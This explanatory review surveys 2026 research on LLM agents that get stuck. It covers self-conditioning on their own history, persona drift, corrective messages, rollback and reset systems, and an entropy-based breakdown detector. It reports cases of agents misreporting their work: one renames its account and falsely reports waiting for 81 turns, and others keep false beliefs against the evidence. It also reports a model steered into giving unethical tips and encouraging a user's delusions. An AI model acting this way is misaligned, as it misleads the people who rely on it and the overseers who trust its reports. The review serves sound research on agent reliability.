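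*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the general claim as an inequality. If *U* stands for the user's messages and *A* for the model's earlier replies, then on average

*p*(correct | *U*, *A*) < *p*(correct | *U*)

The model is more likely to be right if it reads only what the user wrote, which makes sense when the user's messages contain all the facts. In a Vending-Bench breakdown, most of the "user" messages were the same automatic reminder. If its own messages were removed, such an agent would be left with its instructions, any tool results still in the window, and hundreds of requests to continue. It might do better because it would have no gloomy text to continue, but it could also repeat its original mistake.

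That second outcome appeared in an experiment with an actual agent. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, attempt 24 simulated office tasks and changed what the history showed after a failed tool call.

| What the history showed after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
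| The call and its error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Nothing, because the step was deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| A short description of the failure, without the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |

Deleting the failed step returned the model to the same text that had led to the failure. Gumaan had the model always choose the most likely next word, so the same text produced the same bad call. The effect would be weaker if the model chose words with some randomness, as many real agents do. With only 24 tasks, the differences in the number solved are too small to mean much.

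Leaving the failed call in place was also harmful. Across six small models, the average probability of choosing a call, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54 when that call had just failed. It rose further when the call had failed two or three times. Gumaan concludes that the text after a failure must differ from the text before it, and by something other than the failed action itself. A sliding window cannot ensure this, because if an agent has filled the window with one repeated sentence, each copy that drops out is replaced by another and the text stays practically the same.

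### When the history and the world disagree

An agent's mistakes can also leave traces outside its history, such as a wrong order or a deleted file, and these remain after the history is removed. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They saved 319 moments at which an agent had just put a wrong value into a planning grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over from each saved point. The researchers left the wrong value in the grid and varied only the history. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that ended up correct.

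| History given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| Unchanged, with an uninformative note added | 51% |
| Unchanged, with a note that names the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The rewritten history contained the right value and looked clean, but it led to worse results than leaving the history unchanged. One likely reason is that the model treated the square as finished and didn't go back to it. This can't fully explain the result, because most of the loss was in squares the edit hadn't mentioned. The note also differed from the rewritten line in more than truthfulness, since it came as a user message and made clear that work remained.

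A second experiment is closer to the shopkeeping agents. The same two models worked with simulated everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a change to the database had really taken place and, separately, whether the history reported it as a success or a failure. These are the shares of tasks that the models completed:

| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
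|---|---|---|
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |

The top right cell matches the situation in Vending-Bench where the goods had arrived but the history still recorded the restocking as failed. Replacing the report of failure with one of success raised completion by about ten percentage points. Correcting the history therefore helps if the correction is accurate and hurts if it isn't. However, the models in this experiment hadn't broken down, and even with the false report they finished more than a third of their tasks. They could check the database again, and in many cases they repeated the change, but an agent that has declared its business dead may do neither.

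### How a broken agent refills its window

All these experiments began with a wrong number, a failed call or a bad solution, and none with an agent that had a lasting delusion. Sinha and colleagues came closest by reviewing published records of failed agent runs. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These estimates are rough, and because the records cover only failures, they can't be used to work out how many agents repeated a mistake for a while and then recovered.

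Whether the results apply to long breakdowns depends mainly on what the agent writes while its old turns are dropping out. Suppose that a window holds 50 of the agent's messages, and that each new message has a 10% chance of restating a false claim. The window becomes free of the claim only after 50 messages in a row without it, and the chance that any given 50 messages will all leave it out is

0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.005, or about 1 in 200

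If the agent restates the claim in only 2% of its messages, the chance rises to 36%. A sliding window can therefore clear a mistake that the agent rarely mentions, but almost never one that it keeps repeating. The Claude 3.5 Haiku agent in Vending-Bench, for example, accused its supplier every day. Unlike a sliding window, a deliberate reset removes every copy from the context at once, but it may leave copies in the notes.

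The calculation treats each message as independent, but self-conditioning implies that messages influence each other. An agent that happens to write several sensible messages lowers the share of bad ones in its window, which should make the next message more likely to be sensible too. This could make some recoveries look abrupt, although nobody has demonstrated the effect in an agent that had broken down. This explanation also doesn't fit the Gemini 2.0 Flash run very well, since that agent could probably still read its recent pleas when it noticed the date on the email.

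The results on thinking are no more reassuring, because thinking afresh at every turn doesn't help much if the model starts from the same false belief each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, and wrong drafts lowered its score by only a few points in the test by Cheng and colleagues. Yet the same model believed in a saboteur for weeks in the AI Village. In the test, the maths problem stays in the prompt, complete and correct, so a model can reject the draft and start again from the question. In the Village, the false belief was among Gemini's premises, so it didn't treat even a working web search as evidence against the belief.

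## Experiments on what a new message can change

Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in a saboteur lasted through hundreds of context resets, then ended within minutes once other agents started writing to it. A message from outside may therefore help an agent recover when removing old turns does not. Researchers have tested the effect of such messages on chatbots and on agents with fairly short tasks, and the results depend heavily on what the message contains.

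A new message can help a stuck agent in at least three ways. In these invented examples, someone writes to the Vending-Bench agent that has declared its business dead while its goods are in the storeroom.

| What the message does | Example |
|---|---|
| Supplies a fact | "Your goods arrived yesterday afternoon." |
| Prompts a test | "Check what is in the storeroom." |
| Changes the role the model is playing | "Draft a price list for ten soft drinks." |

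The request for a price list might help even though it contains nothing about the delivery. A model that has been writing as a ruined shopkeeper may go back to writing as a competent assistant when it is given an assistant's task.

### Finding the assistant inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this role in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The method has four steps:

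1. Instruct the model to play each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester or ghost. Five different instructions and 240 questions give 1,200 answers per role.
2. Have another model judge which answers really play the role, and discard the rest.
3. Average the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector (a list of numbers) for each role. Do the same for answers the model gives as its normal self.
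4. Subtract the average of the role vectors from the vector for the normal self.

The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis. If *v* is this direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the average activation during a reply, the reply's position on the axis is

*position* = *h* · *v*

A high position on the axis means the model is working much as it does when it acts as its default assistant. The researchers also pushed activations along it. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, but with its activations pushed away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. This clearly resembles Claudius's claim to have visited Evergreen Terrace, although Claudius ran on a model the study didn't cover.

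### Where the next reply falls

Lu and colleagues tracked the models through conversations in which three stronger models played the users. For each pairing of user and model, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The researchers call this movement persona drift.

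They then converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tried to predict the next reply from it. The embedding explained 53% to 77% of the variation (*R*²) in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one.

These results are consistent with each other. Suppose a practical question always leads to a reply at 8 on some scale. If the previous reply was at 2, the change is 6, and if it was at 7, the change is 1. The level of the next reply can therefore be predicted from the question alone, but predicting the size of the change also requires knowing the level of the previous reply. On this reading, the finding is encouraging, since one ordinary request could bring a model back from a long drift.

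| Messages that hold the assistant character | Messages that lead to drift |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Demands that the model reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands that it describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotional disclosures |

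However, the regression doesn't establish that much. A user who presses a model about its consciousness at turn 12 usually does so because of what it wrote at turn 11, so the message carries information about the history. Similarly, a question about unit tests probably comes from a conversation about code. The message may therefore predict the reply partly because it indicates what kind of conversation it comes from.

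The low figure for the change supports the same conclusion. If each reply depended only on the latest message and chance, and successive messages were unrelated, the message should explain half as much of the change as of the position, or about 0.27 to 0.39. The actual figure of 0.10 would be expected if neighbouring messages were much alike. The conversations probably contained few of the sudden switches of subject that would show whether one message can undo a drift.

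One of the case studies did include such a switch. The user told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider tips, and it supplied unethical information on request. The user then asked practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should research investments. After Qwen had answered several of these, its position was back in the normal range for the assistant, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. So ordinary work can restore the assistant character, but here it took several messages and succeeded only half the time. Qwen had also been told to play its role, rather than drifting into it.

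Changing the activations directly gives better evidence that drift contributes to bad behaviour. The researchers replayed conversations with the same user messages but stopped the position from falling below a set level. In one conversation, Qwen had originally encouraged a user's delusions about having discovered a new kind of mind, but in the replay it steered the user towards healthier behaviour instead.

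These experiments differ considerably from the situation of a shopkeeping agent. None of the three models was among the most capable, and none used reasoning. The conversations with a simulated user lasted only fifteen turns, whereas the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent was stuck for hundreds of messages. The axis also measures character, not whether a belief is true. Gemini 2.5 Pro pursued an imagined saboteur with firewall tools and lists of blocked connections, and this technical work might sit close to the assistant end of the axis even though it rested on a delusion.

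### One reminder after thousands of steps

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested much longer histories. They collected 57 real sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, the longest running to thousands of steps. At chosen points they copied the context, added a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. For example, "I don't have preferences" would score higher than enthusiastically choosing Python, which would score low.

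In some copies they inserted a short exchange before the question. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 across ten sessions:

| What the researchers inserted | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange of the same shape (three versions) | 1.90–2.16 |
| A reminder that the model is an AI, with an example of a terse answer | 2.91 |
| The same instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

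Although the reminder with the example is only about 78 tokens long and came after a long session, its effect hardly weakened over the next 100 or so messages. But it included an outright statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which practically gave the model the answer when the researchers then asked about its preferences. Unrelated exchanges about unit conversions or note headings also helped a little, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from any fresh, orderly exchange.

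The size of the drift is also uncertain. When five models judged Claude Sonnet 5's answers across the sessions, their average estimates ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 points, so they disagreed on its direction. Newer models vary widely, with a shift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. The score measures tone, so a high score doesn't mean that the model has its facts right.

Ding and colleagues also tried repeating the session's original goal word for word and asking the model to keep working towards it. The effect of this reminder faded until the answers were close to those of a model that had not received it.

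### Why "Continue" freed no stuck agent

Of the messages tested in experiments, that goal reminder is the most similar to the automatic "Continue" line in Vending-Bench. No recovery in the published traces can be credited to the "Continue" line. A simple reading of the Assistant Axis result suggests it should have done better, because it is always the latest message and is about work.

But the same line came before both the Gemini agent's announcement of failure and its discovery of the date, so the latest message alone did not determine the next reply, at least for this agent. The difference between the replies must have come from the rest of the context or from chance.

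The two findings are compatible if a message must contain something specific to pull a model out of its role. The requests that kept the model in the assistant character had a clear end, such as a finished checklist. "Continue" specifies no task, so the model has little to guide it except its own recent text. Repeating the reminder may have made this worse, because each gloomy reply became another example of how to answer it.

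The o3-mini agent, which knew its next step but kept writing its tool calls as plain text, probably needed a different kind of message. In a small comparison, Ding and colleagues asked drifted models for a single command with no introduction. Models that had received only the identity reminder complied about 30% of the time, while those that had received one example of the right format complied about 95% of the time. A new example of a working tool call might have gotten o3-mini to make proper calls again within a turn, even though older examples were probably still in its context.

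### Restating the whole task

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models complete instructions in one message with splitting them across several. In the split version, a simulated user revealed no more than one piece per turn. In a maths problem about making snowballs, for example, the user first asked how long the job would take and supplied the numbers later. Across six kinds of task, fifteen models did 39% worse on average when the instructions were split. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then build on the wrong answer.

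In one condition, the user finished by restating all the pieces in a single message. The researchers tested this with two models on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated | 66.5% | 76.6% |
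| Every turn repeats all the earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |

The restatement recovered roughly half of the loss. If it never turned a right answer into a wrong one, it rescued about a third of GPT-4o mini's failed conversations and a little over two-fifths of GPT-4o's. Some of these conversations may have recovered simply because the model got another attempt.

The second and fourth rows are the most useful comparison for stuck agents. In both, the model ends up with a message that contains the complete task, and the main difference is the conversation that came before. Performance was 18 percentage points lower after that conversation for GPT-4o mini and 14 points lower for GPT-4o, so even a complete message didn't fully cancel the effect of a bad history.

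In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models again did at least 31% worse when the task came in pieces, but extra training recovered 75% to 100% of the gap. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested the same restatement on systems that look up documents before they answer, and the benefit depended on the search method. BM25, which matches words, found less useful evidence when it searched with the full restatement than with the last piece alone. An agent that searches its own records could have the same problem, since a helpful message may still lead to a poor search.

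Restating the task would probably have done little for the Vending-Bench agents, because their instructions were already in the system prompt at every turn. They lacked the information that the goods had arrived.

### Evidence that agents see and don't use

Agents often receive the facts they need and carry on as before. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could raise or lower a gene's activity, or block the gene, and watch the effects before naming the fault. In 43 of the 60 organisms, a wrong explanation fitted the first observation, but the agent could run an experiment to tell it from the right one.

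Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, typically with 16 experiments still to run. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested the gene G008 in three ways, and each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008, but the agent still blamed G008 fourteen experiments later.

That agent then repaired the organism. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 11, because a change further along the chain of genes can make up for a fault elsewhere. Claudius also got back to work with a false account of what had gone wrong, and these results suggest that agents commonly recover despite misdiagnosing the problem.

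Studies of how often agents revise false beliefs count different things, so no single figure gives the rate. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran science agents more than 25,000 times and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in their reasoning. In 68% of traces the agents ignored evidence, and in 26% they revised a belief because something had refuted it. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing refuted the agent, so agents that did meet a refutation may have revised more often.

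*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of agent teams, again using a Claude model to read them. In 68 of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued unchanged. Agents that made a new plan typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form. These figures understate how often agents correct their mistakes, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and succeeded.

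The paper also describes an agent whose failure resembles those in Vending-Bench. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

An agent can ignore evidence without first committing itself to a belief. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) compared separate runs in which agents analysed either the original data or data altered to support a different answer. Only 61% of runs followed the altered evidence, and 30% still gave the original answer. Those agents can't have been defending something they had written earlier in the same run, so expectations from training may have been enough to make them ignore the evidence.

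Agents are better at giving up a belief when every attempt to act on it fails. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), some commands stopped working during the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash tried the broken commands an average of 0.93 times per task, compared with 2.33 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.67 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The o3-mini agent may have lacked this kind of correction, since it got only the usual reminder when it wrote tool calls as plain text. The Claude 3.5 Haiku agent could accuse its supplier every day without getting an error.

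### Spelling out the comparison

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, traced how a false belief can persist after an observation refutes it. They collected 100 cases from a text-based household task in which an agent had, for example, seen a knife on the table and then gone off to look for one. At several points they asked the model a yes-or-no question about the situation and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. Before acting, the model favoured neither answer strongly. After acting but before seeing the result, it strongly favoured the wrong answer about the outcome, and the actual result weakened this belief only slightly.

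The researchers then added a plain description of the true situation. The agents formed correct beliefs and completed more of the tasks, even though the description repeated a crucial fact they had already seen. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent's second look at its email may have worked in a similar way, although in that case the agent restated the information itself. Because the researchers selected cases of neglect, the experiment can't show how often a plain statement would help in general.

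Gogleva and colleagues came closer to identifying the step that fails. They gave all seven models varying amounts of help with the same 43 records of experiments, each ending just before the diagnosis.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and what each predicts | Nearly all, for six of the seven models |
| The whole record, both faults and what each predicts | 88–100% |
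| The whole record and both faults | 51–74% |
| The whole record only | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and change their minds about it, but they had trouble working out what to expect under each explanation. A message to the Haiku agent might therefore work best if it included those expectations: "If the supplier has cheated you, the storeroom will be empty. If he has delivered, it will hold your order. Check the storeroom." This prompts a test and fixes in advance what the result will mean, so the agent has less room to explain it away. The network test in the AI Village worked in much the same way.

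Agents can also make the comparison themselves. Wang, Leong and colleagues had them write down what they expected, compare it with what they saw and update a written summary of the situation. This raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate by 0.7 to 8 percentage points, depending on the task and the prompting method. Some small models the researchers trained to do this gained far more, up to 32 points.

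General advice to look for contrary evidence has a moderate effect. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), eleven models had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets and learning whether each one obeyed the rule. They often proposed sets that fitted their current guess, which made a wrong guess hard to detect. Instructions based on methods for reducing this bias in people raised the discovery rate from 42% to 56%. *Ask WhAI* (2025), a small simulation of doctors working on a case, suggests that naming a specific contradiction helps. The agents changed their beliefs most reliably when a moderator or a prompt did this. Later evidence that was only in the patient's file often failed to outweigh an early note.

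A message that can correct a false belief can also overturn a true one. In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025), misleading tool results led models to abandon correct answers, though less often when the researchers limited the authority given to the tool's output. Gogleva and colleagues also showed models results that couldn't distinguish between two explanations, and the models switched explanations without good reason in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. A test proposed to a stuck agent should therefore be one whose result depends on whether the agent is right.

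## Experiments on resets, rollback and retained memory

A rollback returns an agent and its environment to an earlier saved state, and the agent may carry a written note back with it. This can remove old turns from the context and damage from the environment, both of which a message leaves in place. In 2026 three research teams built systems that work this way and tested them with individual parts switched off. These tests separate the effect of losing old turns from the effect of rewriting notes better than any of the documented recoveries can. The agents were stuck on engineering jobs, puzzles and simulated science experiments. Some held on to false beliefs, but none had delusions on the scale of Gemini 2.5 Pro's imagined saboteur.

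### When to go back, how far and with what

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) appeared first of the three, in August. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presented Rollback-Induced Reflection in September, and *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presented ReTRAIL in October.

| | AgentRewind | Rollback-Induced Reflection | ReTRAIL |
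|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to go back | The agent | A reviewer | The agent, after special training |
| How far | To any of up to 80 saved points | To the latest point that seems free of the obstacle | To any earlier state |
| What the software restores | Context and workspace files | Context and simulated world, or files | Context and simulated world |
| What survives | All the agent's notes | Goal, facts, past results and the latest failure analysis | All the agent's reflections |

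AgentRewind saves the context and files each time the model is about to act. When an outside check rejects the agent's work, the agent chooses between repairing it and going back to an earlier saved point. Before going back, the agent writes notes about the attempt it is abandoning, such as which ideas proved wrong. The software then restores the files, removes the history after the chosen point and adds the notes. It can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a sent email.

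An agent in a real breakdown may not notice that it is stuck, so Yu's team added a reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions. The agent can ask for a review, but the reviewer also steps in by itself after *L* steps:

*L* = 4 + (1 − *ρ*)(8 − 4)

Here *ρ* is the urgency, from 0 to 1, that the reviewer assigned at its last check. The reviewer checks again after four steps if the urgency is 1, and after eight if it is 0. If it decides to roll back, the model first picks the stretch of history that probably contains the mistake, then the latest saved point in that stretch where the obstacle would be gone. The memory leaves out where the agent is and what it is carrying, because the rollback has just changed both.

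ReTRAIL relies on training. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a small model, Qwen3-4B, both when to go back and what to write down. They rewarded each written reflection by

*r* = *v*<sub>next</sub> − *v*<sub>abandoned</sub>

where *v*<sub>abandoned</sub> is the progress the agent had made from the restored point before giving up, and *v*<sub>next</sub> is its progress from the same point on the next try. If it first completed one subgoal and then three, the reflection earns 2. The reward depends on what the agent does next and not on whether the reflection is true, so a false note as convenient as Claudius's could earn as much as an accurate one.

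### Going back compared with carrying on

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 items. After each submission the agent learned only the first item it had failed. A run ended in failure when five submissions in a row failed on the same item.

| After a rejected submission, the agent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| carries on from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
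| starts again from scratch, with a record of its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| can go back to a chosen point, with its notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Restarting is not always better than carrying on. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of programming tasks, agents that restarted solved 70.8%, those that carried on solved 78.7%, and those with AgentRewind solved 83.1%.

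In one assignment, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay exactly as they were. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. The agent that carried on made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. The agent that restarted got the originals back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step with its repairs intact and a note about the harmful setting, and it passed every check.

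Another experiment resembles the replay test that could settle what caused a recovery. The researchers took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and made two identical copies of each, including the files. They told both copies about the repeated failure and asked for a different approach, but only one copy could roll back to an earlier state. Of the 50 copies that could roll back, 15 finished the assignment, compared with four of the 50 that could not.

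Rollback-Induced Reflection produced smaller gains. It beat the best rival method by an average of 3 to 7 percentage points across three sets of tasks, depending on the model. The rival methods included Reflexion, which restarts a failed task with a written reflection.

ReTRAIL's results suggest that the ability to go back helps little by itself. When Ye's team gave five other trained models the same option, the models' average success changed by between −1.6 and +0.3 points, while ReTRAIL gained 5.6 points.

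### Old turns, files and notes

The most informative AgentRewind test used GPT-5.4 and switched off one part of the rollback at a time. The first row shows results for the agent that simply carries on.

| Removes old turns? | Restores files? | Keeps a note? | Assignments solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 62.2% |
| yes | yes | no | 51.2% |
| yes | no | yes | 43.9% |
| no | yes | yes | 65.9% |
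| yes | yes | yes | 87.8% |

A rollback without a note did worse than no rollback. Zhuang's team had set the model to almost always choose its most likely next word, so an agent returned to the same text and files with no new information probably tended to repeat its mistake. Gumaan's small model behaved similarly when he deleted its failed calls. This kind of rollback also discards any repairs the agent had made since the saved point.

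Removing the old turns without restoring the files was even worse, even with a note. The agent then saw a history from before its changes, but the files still contained them. This agrees with what Pakhomov and colleagues found when they cleaned an agent's history but left its error in place. A context reset in a real business has the same problem, since it can't recover money already spent.

The fourth row shows that old turns are harmful in themselves, since leaving the abandoned attempt in the context lowered performance by 22 points even with the files restored and a note written. Losing old turns can therefore do a lot to help an agent recover, but in this experiment it did so only when the agent also had a note and the files matched its history.

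Three of the eight possible combinations are missing. One removes old turns and changes nothing else, which is roughly what a sliding window does. Another adds a note and changes nothing else. It is the closest to what Claudius did, and Yu and colleagues tested a version of it on 271 simulated science tasks.

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 31.4% | 70.1% |
| Written reflection, no rollback | 34.0% | 75.6% |
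| Rollback, no reflection shown to the agent | 35.4% | 74.2% |
| Return to the very start, with reflection | 35.8% | 71.6% |
| Rollback to a chosen point, with reflection | 36.7% | 79.7% |

With a third model, DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary agent solved 67.9% of tasks, compared with 70.5% with reflection alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both. A note can therefore help even when the old turns stay and the environment is left as it is, though only by about 3 to 6 points in these tests. The differences for the smallest model amount to a handful of tasks.

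Rollback without a reflection did no harm here, unlike in AgentRewind. But the reviewer could still consult the memory when it chose where to go back to, so the rollback wasn't entirely without memory. The restarts in both studies also kept a written record of earlier failures, so neither study shows what an empty context does by itself.

### When the retained lesson is wrong

Any error in a note survives the rollback along with the note. Yu's team instructed the model to state the conditions under which something had failed and never to claim that it was impossible in general. They reasoned that the next attempt follows the note literally, so an unqualified "X does not work" would rule out X under all conditions.

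The instruction didn't always work. In one household simulation, DeepSeek-V3 had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel instead, and because it could hold only one object, it couldn't pick up anything else. Each attempt returned the message "Nothing happens." The model concluded that it couldn't interact with the cloth, and its memory eventually contained four entries to that effect. The first rollbacks returned it to a point where it was already holding the towel. The fourth returned it to the start, when it was holding nothing and could have taken the cloth, but it picked up the towel again. It used up its 100 steps without finishing the task.

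Yu's team attributes the repetition after the fourth rollback to the false entries in the agent's memory. Those entries gave the agent no reason to try the cloth, but it had also picked up the towel on its first attempt, when its memory was empty, so it may simply have been inclined to start that way. Rerunning the task from the same point with the entries deleted would show whether they caused the repetition.

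In another failure, the agent's lesson was vague. The agent had to make red paper and found a recipe that said to mix paper and red paint. When it couldn't pick up the paper, it noted that it needed the correct name or method. Over 14 rollbacks it read the recipe 13 times and tried 39 ways of referring to the paper, but it never used the command "mix". The correction in Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory had a similar weakness. It stayed there for at least a week but didn't improve the agent's clicking.

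A rollback can also succeed when the agent has misdiagnosed its failure. One agent tried to move a battery into a box in the bedroom, but the battery was in the workshop. The simulation returned an unrecognised-command error, so the agent blamed its wording and recorded in memory that moving things required the correct syntax. The rollback happened to return the agent to the workshop, where the same command to pick up the battery worked. Anyone who read only the agent's notes would have credited the recovery to better wording.

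All three examples are single runs that the researchers chose as instructive, so they don't show how often wrong lessons matter. They do suggest that a note helps mainly when it leads to an action the agent would not otherwise have taken.

The reviewer is also instructed to let the agent continue if it believes something that its memory already contradicts, because a rollback undoes decisions but not beliefs. This rule is relevant to longer breakdowns, such as that of the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent in Vending-Bench. Returning the simulation to the morning of the failed restocking would have put the goods back in transit. The agent needed to learn to wait for the second email, and a one-line note could have given it that information.

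### What the entropy measure counts as a meltdown

A system that resets agents automatically must first detect a breakdown. One candidate for this is the entropy measure that Khanal and colleagues devised and applied to 23,392 runs by ten open models on 396 tasks. It flags a breakdown when entropy is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier.

Suppose that an agent's last five calls went to four tools, one of which it used twice. The shares are then 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and

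*H* = −0.4 log<sub>2</sub> 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 ≈ 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92

Five calls can divide among tools in only seven ways:

| Calls per tool | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | no |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 | no |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 | no |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 | no |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | no |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | yes |

An agent meets the threshold for a meltdown whenever its last five calls went to at least four different tools and the five before them were less varied. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, changes it, runs the tests and reads another file meets the first condition, although this is an ordinary way to fix a program.

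This casts doubt on the study's most surprising result. DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown in 19% of the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while none of the other eight models exceeded 4%. Yet these two completed the largest share of the work on those tasks. The researchers attribute this to strong models trying ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. But one of the spirals they describe, repeated calls to one tool with slightly different inputs, would lower the entropy. The high rates may only mean that strong models use more of their tools. The researchers have put off comparing the measure with hand-labelled runs, so its accuracy is unknown.

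The longest kinds of breakdown also couldn't occur in these runs, because the scaffold stopped an agent that made exactly the same call three times within six steps and ended a run if the agent kept replying in plain text after three reminders. These rules would have cut off the o3-mini agent in Vending-Bench almost immediately, and probably the Gemini agent hundreds of messages before it noticed the date on its email.

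The measure would also be hard to extend to detect recoveries, because entropy that drops back below the threshold might mean either that the agent is working sensibly again or that it has started repeating itself.

Khanal's team proposes resetting an agent when a meltdown begins. The software would save the state of the task, open a fresh context window and continue from the last point known to be good. They expect this to help the strongest models most, but left testing to future work. If the meltdown measure does flag ordinary work, this system would interrupt many healthy runs. The AgentRewind results are another concern, because agents did badly when their context was rolled back without their files.

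### Notes alongside a full history

The same study compared ordinary agents with agents that could save notes, which the scaffold then showed them at every turn. The score is the weighted share of each task that the agent completed, averaged over the two longest groups of tasks.

| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 |
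| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The other six models lost 0.03 or less, and none gained. In AgentRewind, removing the note led to a 37-point drop, but the note served a different purpose there. After a rollback, it is the only trace of the failed attempt. In the reliability study, the agents also kept their history, so a note mostly repeated what they could already read. Writing it took one of their 70 steps, and showing it at every turn filled part of a fixed allowance of text. Khanal's team attributes the losses to this overhead.

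The result is a good reason not to give every agent a notebook in the hope of making it more reliable. It provides little evidence about agents whose old turns are no longer in their context, and the researchers didn't examine whether false notes prolonged any failures.

### Whether summarising ends a breakdown

Compaction also removes old turns, but it replaces them with a summary. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write that heavy summarising can let an agent get through a long task with a short context window, at some risk to correctness.

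Condensing the history could help a broken agent because, like a reset, it removes all the old messages at once. Thirty announcements that the business is dead might become a single line, leaving the model far fewer gloomy messages to continue from. Condensing helped considerably in ReTRAIL. When Ye's team replaced the written reflection with the full text of the abandoned attempt, success over up to three attempts fell from 95.3% to 69.7% in the puzzle game Minesweeper and from 93.7% to 87.2% in the box-pushing game Sokoban.

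Automatic summaries would probably do less well than these reflections. The ReTRAIL model was trained to write useful reflections, it wrote them in response to failed attempts, and the software then restored the game. In Minesweeper, a failed attempt can also reveal where a mine is, so a reflection may include a fact that the model could not have deduced in the next attempt. Compaction produces a summary when the context window is full, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and leaves the environment unchanged.

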